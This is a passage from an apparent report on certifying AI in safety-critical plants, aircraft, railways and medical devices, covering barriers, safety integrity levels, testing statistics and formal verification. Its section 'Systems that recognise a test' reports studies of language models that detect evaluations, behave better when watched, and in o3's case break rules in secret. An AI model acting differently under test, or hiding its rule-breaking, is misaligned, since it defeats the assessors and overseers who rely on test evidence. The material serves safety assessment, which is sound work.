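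The limiter suits certification because it is small and has precise requirements. The vendor can retrain the dosing model without reopening the limiter's approval, as long as the limiter doesn't have to intervene more often than expected at approval. The enforcement module in *Governable AI* is a recent example of such a barrier, but similar barriers have constrained pilots and railway signallers for decades.

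### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha set out a design called the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- The **complex controller** does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network.
- The **fallback controller** is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe, although it may do the job less well.
- The **switching rule**, which engineers also verify, gives control to the fallback when the system gets close to the edge of safe operation.

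Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A limiter corrects one command at a time, whereas the fallback in a Simplex system temporarily takes full control. A full takeover is necessary when safety depends on a sequence of actions, such as pulling an aircraft out of a dive.

The switching rule must trigger the fallback before the system reaches a limit, because the fallback needs time and room to work. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there. The AI may stay in control only while every state the system could reach before the fallback takes effect is recoverable.

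Suppose an AI drives a truck around a port at 10 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s². Half a second passes between a sensor reading and the brakes taking hold. The truck then needs

10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 17.5 metres

to stop. This assumes that the AI keeps to a steady speed during the half-second. If it could accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, the truck would reach 11 metres per second and need 20.4 metres. On wet ground that halves the braking, it would need 35.5 metres. If the truck can't detect wet ground, the designer has to use the largest figure, and the truck will brake for many obstacles that the AI would have avoided.

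Delays in a process plant can be much longer. If water takes 40 minutes to travel from the coagulant pump to the cloudiness meter, a switching rule that uses only the meter won't react until 40 minutes of badly treated water has entered the plant, so the rule also has to check the dose and the incoming water.

ASTM International, a standards body, codified runtime assurance for aircraft in its standard practice F3269. The 2021 version also covers checks on the monitor's inputs. In Europe, a barrier doesn't exempt the network behind it from EASA's learning assurance.

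### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has a barrier of this kind, with the pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system pulled the aircraft out.

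The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

This order came from experience. The F-16 already had six warning systems, but Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to warnings, and other pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early. Operators may also switch off a barrier that interferes too often, leaving no protection. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene, and the pilot can override it.

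Its record is good. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but the saves are specific events, which makes them easier to check than the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

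Shapiro reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic climbs in testing without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in about 560 uses. That reliability is very useful for a pilot who would otherwise die, but a chemical plant or a railway would normally need stronger evidence.

### When the barrier causes the accident

A barrier that can take control can also cause an accident, much as MCAS did in the two 737 MAX crashes. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, cite the MAX in a report for the FAA on bringing Auto GCAS to light aircraft. They argue that a developer must show more than that the system prevents collisions. They use a risk ratio:

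(collisions it can't prevent + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) ÷ collisions without it

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. If 8 are beyond what the system is designed to prevent, it fails to prevent another 4, and it causes 3 new ones, the ratio is 0.15. A ratio below 1 means fewer collisions overall, but LeClair and colleagues propose stricter limits on creating a new risk than on failing to avoid an existing one. The system could fail to avoid terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but could create a collision risk where there was none only once in 100,000 hours en route, or once in 10,000 near an airport. Their report isn't FAA policy.

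They also propose keeping the collision logic separate from the autopilot. The logic can send a climb command, but the autopilot carries it out only at its normal rates, so a false command can't cause an abrupt maneuver. The pilot can disconnect the system immediately.

An override is harder to justify when the barrier surrounds an AI. The AI must not be able to use the override, or the barrier would give no protection against a malicious command. A night operator may need it if the barrier fails, but a manager could also use it to keep production going. The plant could require two people to operate the override together and could record each use.

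### Safety integrity levels

Engineers need to know how reliable a barrier has to be before they can certify it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants. A level applies to a complete safety function, including the sensor, the logic that makes the decision, and the valve or switch that carries it out.

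| SIL | Chance of failure per demand, if demands come no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

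A demand is an occasion when the barrier has to act to prevent harm. The 1,670 test climbs alone would support a SIL 2 claim for Auto GCAS.

The figures in the table apply mainly to hardware. For software, each higher level requires stricter development methods, as under DO-178C. Higher levels also require assessors to be more independent. A controller with a SIL 3 certificate doesn't by itself give a plant a SIL 3 function, because a cheap meter or a sticking valve can bring the whole function down to SIL 1.

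### How reliable a dosing barrier must be

Suppose the AI at a waterworks creates 0.5 dangerous demands a year, or one every two years, and the town will accept one accident in 10,000 years. The barrier may then fail on no more than

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 0.5 = 2 in 10,000 demands

which is SIL 3.

Now suppose that on 1% of these demands, a sensor fault blinds the barrier. The barrier can't act, so accidents happen at a rate of

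0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

or one every 200 years, which is 50 times the target. Upgrading the rest of the barrier to SIL 4 would make almost no difference.

A shared sensor is especially dangerous because one fault can both cause the demand and disable the barrier. If the cloudiness meter reads too high, the AI adds more coagulant than the water needs, and a barrier that uses the same meter will let the dose through. A second meter of a different type is a better investment than a more reliable processor. If it catches 99 out of 100 of these faults, the ones it misses will cause one accident in 20,000 years. That uses half of the town's allowance, so the barrier can fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the other demands.

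The figure of 0.5 demands a year also needs evidence, even though nobody is certifying the AI. Under IEC 61511, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless that system itself meets the standard. A vendor therefore can't justify a weak barrier by claiming that its AI is almost perfect. The operator must also compare the actual number of demands with the assumed one under the standard. This is particularly important for a learned controller, because it may learn to run the plant close to the limit if its developers train it with the barrier in place and don't penalise it for triggering the barrier.

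### What changes when demands are frequent

If the AI creates a dangerous demand every week, dividing the target by 52 gives a limit of about 2 failures per million demands, which is stricter than even SIL 4. But at that demand rate, the division no longer works for hardware faults.

When demands are rare, technicians can find a broken barrier in a routine test before anyone needs it. If they test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the barrier is broken at any given moment is half its yearly failure rate. To meet the limit of 2 in 10,000, it can then fail dangerously no more than once in 2,500 years on average. With monthly tests, it could fail about once in 200 years and still meet the limit.

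With weekly demands, a barrier that breaks will probably face a demand before the next monthly test, so almost every dangerous failure leads to an accident and the tests no longer help much. The barrier must therefore fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 times in 100 million hours, which is close to the strict end of SIL 3.

Demands have become about 100 times more frequent, but the hardware needs to be only four times as reliable as it was with yearly tests. A utility that distrusts every estimate about its AI can therefore assume that the AI always commands a dangerous dose and still have a reliability requirement that engineers can meet, which is a strong argument for certifying the barrier.

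It doesn't apply to faults that depend on the situation, such as a design error or the shared sensor. If demands come weekly and the sensor makes the barrier miss 1% of them, the town will have an accident about every two years. Anyone who relies on a barrier to contain a poor AI therefore has to examine the barrier's inputs and design most carefully.

### Railway interlocking

Railways have certified the barrier instead of the decision-maker for well over a century. A signaller chooses which trains go where, but an interlocking keeps a signal from showing green until the points ahead are locked in position, the track is clear and no conflicting route is set. Victorian engineers built interlockings from metal bars that blocked the levers, and Britain made them compulsory on passenger lines in 1889. Later versions use relays or computers, and modern ones normally have to meet SIL 4.

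The interlocking applies the same rules whether a request comes from an expert, a trainee or a program that sets routes automatically. A railway could replace that program with a learned one without changing the interlocking. The new program might make trains late, but it couldn't set two conflicting routes.

Certifying a barrier has to include its installation and maintenance at each site, as the 1988 Clapham Junction rail accident shows. A technician working on the signals left an old wire in place, which touched a relay and fed current to it. The rules of the interlocking were sound, but the false current made the track register as clear, so a signal failed to turn red behind a stopped train. Another train ran into the stopped one, and 35 people died. An independent wiring check would have found the mistake, but nobody had carried one out.

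Railways also have unusually simple rules. A section of track is either occupied or clear, and a red signal normally leads to a safe state. A dosing limit is almost as simple, but the safe dose changes with the condition of the river.

### What the functional safety standards say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above. It says little about an AI that sits outside the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of this gap by classifying AI according to its role:

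| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety function while it runs | A network decides when to close the outlet |
| B | Used to develop the safety function | A language model helps to write the limiter's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The dosing AI changes how often the limiter must act |
| D | Outside and kept separate, with no effect on it | An AI plans staff holidays |

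The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they leave gaps that developers can fill with other known methods, and for Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A deep network that decides when to close the outlet would be much harder to approve than the same network at Level C, where an ordinary limiter can contain its errors. The report describes this use of a conventional function to supervise the AI and keep it within safe limits.

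TR 5469 gives information and advice but no requirements, so a plant can't claim to comply with it. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, along with guidance and worked examples. An assessor could then check an AI system against a common text instead of negotiating the rules for each project.

### The 2025 guidance for industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies recommends much of this arrangement for industrial plants, although it doesn't use the term "Simplex". Under the guidance, operators should set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and have failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should limit how far an AI can control equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices them, and update their existing safety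 procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back into the control network. An AI that only gives advice can work this way, but one that adjusts a pump needs a connection into the network, and the barrier has to be on that connection.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a figure for how often a failsafe may fail, so a plant still needs IEC 61511 to decide how reliable its barrier must be. The agencies also say that operators can move from fixed safety thresholds to increasingly sophisticated anomaly detection as they gain experience. A more sophisticated detector may catch faults that a fixed limit misses, but if it is a learned component, the plant has to assure machine learning inside the barrier, which certifying the barrier was meant to avoid. It would be safer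 to keep the fixed limit and add the detector as an alarm.

Grosvenor and colleagues give a related reason for keeping the final check outside the AI. A learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions its training didn't cover, so its confidence can't replace an independent check.

### Checking an AI's plans before they run

A barrier can also check several steps of a plan at once. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, combine an AI with a conventional program, called a solver, that finds safe and economical actions but is slow. The method works like this:

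1. The AI proposes the next few actions, such as four settings for a battery.
2. A trusted verifier simulates them and stops at the first one that would break a constraint.
3. A second check shortens the plan further if the safe actions would cost too much.
4. The system carries out whatever remains. If nothing does, the solver chooses the next action.

The "certificate" here is a mathematical check on a plan, not an assessor's approval.

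Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on the battery task. Without the checks, one model broke a constraint in 98% of runs and another in every run, but no model's plan led to a violation when the checks were in place. On a harder task, deciding which power stations to run, a small language model made the system on average 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone, but costs rose by 2.1%.

The simulations produced no violations because the design prevents unsafe actions as long as the verifier is always right and the solver always has a safe action available. Both assumptions held in the simulations, but at a real plant the verifier's model of the river could be wrong, and in some situations no safe action may be left. The tests are better evidence about performance than about safety, because they show that a strict check can leave most of an AI's advantage intact.

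Zhou and colleagues also tested the system against a hostile program that knew exactly how the checks worked. The system rejected every plan and called the solver at each step, so it stayed safe but lost all the extra speed. An operator who depended on that speed would still have a problem, such as a schedule that arrived too late to use.

### How much performance is lost

A barrier reduces performance by keeping the AI away from the limit and by interrupting it when nothing is wrong. The first loss depends heavily on how strong the fallback is. An F-16 climbing at 5 G has about 4 G left after gravity to bend its path upwards, whereas a 2 G climb leaves only 1 G. At the same speed and dive angle, the gentler climb needs about four times the height, so the system must intervene much earlier. According to LeClair and colleagues, certified autopilots generally stay below 2 G, which makes needless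 interventions harder to avoid in light aircraft. Their early flight tests suggest that a choice of escape routes helps, because the aircraft can turn away from a mountain as well as climb over it.

The benefit lost to interruptions depends on how often they happen and how much worse the fallback performs. The AI at Drayton Valley reportedly cut chemical use by 13%. Suppose a barrier there wrongly returned the plant to its old dosing method for six hours once a month. The plant would run without the AI for 0.8% of the year, and the saving would fall from 13% to about 12.9%. The port truck would lose far more if it had to stop 35 metres from every parked container. Its owner could recover some of the loss with a sensor that reliably detects dry ground, but the sensor would then be part of the barrier and would need certifying too.

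## How much testing and proof can establish about an AI system

A simple barrier can keep a dosing controller within safe limits, but it can't do the same for a chest-scan tool, because a device that could spot a wrongly ranked scan would have to read the scan itself. Whoever certifies the tool therefore has to know how often its network is wrong. Advocates of certification and of technical enforcement disagree about whether anyone can know that. The answer depends mostly on how rare the errors have to be.

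### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, an assessor can rule out any *p* that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

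*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The failure rate given earlier for the F-16's collision-avoidance system comes from it.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 trials | 8 years at one trial a day |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 trials | 82 years at one trial a day |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one system |

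A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7. If the developer retrains the model to correct the failure, the count of trials restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

For the chest-scan tool, the relevant trials are scans that show a collapsed lung. If one scan in 200 shows one, a hospital needs 600,000 scans to collect 3,000 such cases, and a radiologist has to confirm each case. The scans must also resemble those the tool will be used on.

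### The arguments of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways engineers had proposed to get around this arithmetic and rejected all of them for software that must almost never fail.

The simplest way to shorten testing is to run many copies of the system at once. A system that just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

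Another approach is to remove bugs one by one and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years, because a bug that hardly ever causes a failure is so hard to detect.

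The third is to have separate teams write several versions and combine the versions' outputs by voting. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the versions fail independently, multiply the two rates, and claim a joint failure rate about 1,000 times too low.

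Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only one chance in a million of another billion.

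Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods, which matters for any certificate that relies on process. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. EASA's learning assurance has no such run of successes yet. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good process and good test results together justify more confidence than either alone, but found the gain too small to validate extremely high reliability in complex software, and concluded that nobody had a way to do so.

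Butler and Finelli found one exception, a slow-acting system that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 32. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. But a dosing controller could be slow enough, and 1,000 computers running in parallel would finish the testing in under two weeks.

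The claim then depends on how accurate the simulator is. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But they warn that doubts about the test equipment, and about the method for judging whether each answer was right, limit what such tests can establish. If a simulator gets the chemistry of the river wrong in one situation out of 10,000, a billion runs can't show that the controller is safe in that situation.

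### Counting what engineers already know

Strigini also helped to develop a reply to the pessimistic figures. Assessors usually start with some opinion, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference so that they can use what they know without claiming to know more. Bayesian statistics updates a prior belief with evidence, but it normally needs a complete probability distribution for that belief, and nobody can justify one for a new self-driving car. The conservative version asks only for a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". It then uses the distribution that fits this belief and leads to the lowest final confidence.

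Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no worse than a goal *ε*, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below a less demanding limit *p*. The result of Zhao and colleagues implies that the number of failure-free trials needed is about

*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

where 19 comes from the 19-to-1 odds that correspond to 95%.

They applied the method to deaths on American roads, where human drivers cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than the classical calculation requires.

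In the favourable case, the 3 in the rule of three falls to about 0.75. This reduction is useful when the required reliability is modest, since 750 trials could replace 3,000. But an assessor who was equally confident that a system was 100 times better than the aviation target would still need some 750 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years.

The saving also depends on where the 90% came from. The starting belief carries so much weight that someone who begins 95% confident needs no tests under this formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers have verified by conventional means, since nobody can yet prove that the design of the learned parts is correct. It would then largely be confidence in those subsystems. However long the test, their method never supports a claim better than the original goal.

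Poor records can undermine the calculation too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that can stop a self-driving car and makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish needless stops from possible collisions. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Analysts also may not know whether the monitor was right to brake, because they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it with a model.

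### What mathematicians have proved about neural networks

Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover every input within a stated range. The best-known example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied 45 prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes a few numbers describing the positions, courses and speeds of the drone and another aircraft, and outputs either advice to turn or "clear of conflict".

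Researchers have proved that a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the network's advice. No number of test flights could establish these results, because each covers infinitely many situations.

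Each network has 300 ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can search them for an input that breaks the rule. But 300 units with two options each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, delays the choice for each unit and often avoids having to make many of the choices at all. If the search ends without finding a bad input, none exists in the range. The method can still be very slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm for it is always fast.

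Verification tools have improved a great deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that 13 tools entered in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, and splits the problem into smaller ones where the limits are too loose. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters, are now among the smaller ones on the problem list. The largest network, which recognises objects in photographs, has 138 million.

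Network size alone exaggerates what proofs can establish, because the statements to be proved about large networks are much narrower. For the 138-million-parameter network, the task is to determine whether a small change to a particular photograph can alter the label, and in some cases only one pixel may change. The contest also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with the models behind chatbots, but their designers cut them down to about 70,000 parameters to make the proofs manageable. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

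A proof of this kind about the aircraft landing aid would show, for one image only, that slight noise doesn't change where the network places the runway corners. Researchers have tried to cover more images by attaching a second network that generates them. One contest problem does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs are then just four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the surroundings. The proof covers every image the second network can generate, but a real camera may capture images outside that set.

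A proof also applies only to a mathematical description, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, while the computer on the aircraft rounds its numbers. Rounding can change the result when an output is close to the limit, so Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the contest rules for 2026. Users also have to trust the verification program. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the second-place tool over two months.

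A dosing controller is a much better candidate for proof than a landing aid. If its network has a dozen inputs and a few hundred units, a vendor could try to prove that it never lowers the coagulant dose when the incoming water gets cloudier, or that the dose stays within stated limits across the whole operating domain. A regulator could reasonably demand such proofs, which would rule out some dangerous behaviour completely but wouldn't establish that the dose was right for the river water on a given day.

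### A statistical certificate

For networks too large to verify, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that rests on sampling. It has two stages. A public authority first decides how often the system may fail and which variations in its input it must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then estimates the failure rate with a method called RoMA, which needs no access to the inside of the model:

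1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly and make many random variations of it within the permitted range.
2. For each variation, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if they don't, try a mathematical transformation that may make them fit.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would pass the limit.

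An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The first stage would fill a gap in the EU AI Act, which leaves the provider to judge how much risk is acceptable. The evidence for the second stage is encouraging for small networks. Levy and Perl cite a 2025 comparison on ACAS Xu networks with 300 units, where an exact method can calculate the share of bad inputs. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks.

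The formal guarantee, however, requires the scores to follow a bell curve. When Levy and Perl added random typing errors to the text given to language models, the scores often failed the check for this, even after the transformation. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case, but Levy and Perl accept that the guarantee no longer holds.

The assumption is also hardest to check where it matters most. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A few thousand samples show the shape of the middle but almost nothing about that far edge, where a narrow group of bad inputs could go undetected. Agreement to within one percentage point doesn't help either, since one percentage point is 10 million times larger than one in a billion.

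Levy and Perl nevertheless set a target of one failure in a billion hours for their example, an automatic braking system. They describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate, and they leave a trial on a real system to future work. The margin for sampling error alone would probably prevent such a trial from confirming that the system met the target. They calculate that margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs for a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence. Testing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. A margin of one in 1,000 requires 2.3 million inputs, which a developer could manage.

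### Systems that recognise a test

All these statistics assume that a system behaves in a test as it does in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with a "defeat device", software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

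The cars had passed their tests, and 3,000 more passes in the same laboratory would not have revealed the discrepancy between laboratory and road results. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The software was simple, so a vendor could do something similar with a dosing controller. The same problem could also arise by accident, for example if a network learned to respond differently to a simulator's unnaturally smooth readings.

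General-purpose AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 conversations and tasks into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test.

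There is some evidence that AI models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal signals that it was in a test, misbehaviour became more common in some settings. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in the same year that special training cut secretive rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it broke fewer rules when it did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. These experiments used contrived situations and models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the problem applies to any model that can tell a test from real use.

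Its effect on the rule of three is easy to work out. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the rest provide evidence, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *n*]

An assessor who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can normally claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, the trials support no claim. The assessor doesn't know what share the model recognises, and can't learn this from the model's output if the output never mentions suspecting a test.

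The best way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make the test identical to real use. A plant can run a dosing controller on live readings with the pump disconnected, so that nothing in the data shows that it is a test. Mathematical proof avoids the problem because it covers every input in the range, whether or not it looks like a test. But the models most likely to recognise a test are far too large for anyone to prove much about them.

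### Where evidence alone is enough

For a narrow, fixed system such as the dosing controller or the scan tool, testing can support a certificate for about one failure in 1,000 demands, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, because a serious developer can collect 3,000 representative cases and have people check the answers. One in 10,000 is possible where cases are plentiful, or where engineers have good independent evidence that their simulator is accurate. British nuclear inspectors accept no claim stronger than one in 10,000 for conventional protection software.

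Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 to readers treating such numbers from their paper as fixed limits, and they were right that the limit varies with the system and the evidence. A small network with proofs of its main safety properties deserves more confidence than its test record alone would justify. But no research since 1993 has made it possible to show that a learned component fails at most once in a billion hours. A certificate claiming that rate would mostly reflect the assessor's trust in the developer's methods, so the safety of the whole system has to come from something else, such as a separate barrier.

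For a general-purpose model that may recognise tests, clean results don't support even the one-in-1,000 claim unless the assessor can show that the model couldn't tell the tests from real work.

Experience in use can extend these limits. If 1,000 waterworks ran the same controller for a year without a dangerous error, their 8.8 million hours would support a claim of about one failure in 2.9 million hours. The trial would expose the towns to any dangerous errors, which is a good reason to start with a few plants and a reliable barrier. All the plants would also have to keep the same version for the whole year, because the vendor would have to restart the count if it retrained the model.

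## What happens to an approval when the system changes: medical devices and road vehicles

Restarting the count of trials after every retraining is the strictest way to treat an update, but it also delays corrections. If a chest-scan tool misreads images from a new brand of scanner, patients benefit if the vendor can fix it quickly. But a vendor that may change anything after approval can soon be selling a product that no assessor has examined. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles have tried several arrangements between these extremes.

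### Approving a change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. In December 2022, Congress created an exception called the predetermined change control plan. The vendor describes future changes in its application, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the vendor can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan sets out the modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

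Suppose the FDA authorised the chest-scan tool for scanners from two manufacturers, and the vendor expects hospitals to start buying from a third. With invented figures, its plan might say:

1. The vendor will retrain the network to read the third manufacturer's scans as well. The tool will still look for the same conditions, and will still only reorder the radiologist's list.
2. The vendor will test each new version on scans from five hospitals that supplied no training data. These will include 300 confirmed collapsed lungs from the new scanners and 300 from the old ones. The tool must mark at least 95% of each group as urgent, and no more than 5% of healthy scans.
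3. Retraining could make the tool worse on the old scanners, and extra false alarms could push real emergencies down the list. The tests in step 2 measure both.

The retrained version finds 291 of the 300 collapsed lungs on the new scanners (97%) but only 279 on the old ones (93%), so the vendor can't release it, even though hospitals with new scanners would benefit. After more training, the tool finds 288 on the new scanners and 287 on the old ones. It also passes the false-alarm test, so the vendor releases it and updates the instructions. The FDA doesn't have to approve this version. If the vendor also wanted the tool to find broken ribs, it would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover them. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

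The protection depends on how the vendor writes the tests. If the plan compared each version with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 96% to 86% without failing a test. The fixed minimum of 95% prevents this. Repeated attempts are harder to control. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a vendor that tries 20 of them, each on fresh scans, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer should therefore ask the vendor to limit the number of attempts, or at least to report the failures.

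The EU AI Act similarly requires no new conformity assessment when a system that keeps learning in use changes in ways the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation. For a dosing controller, however, the provider writes the plan, judges whether a later change falls within it, and carries out the new assessment if it doesn't.

### How good the original evidence was

A change plan extends an earlier authorisation, so any weakness in the evidence for that authorisation carries over to the plan. The FDA's list of AI devices, which the agency warns isn't comprehensive, had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it prospectively on patients. *1,357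 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next when each is authorised by comparison with the one before.

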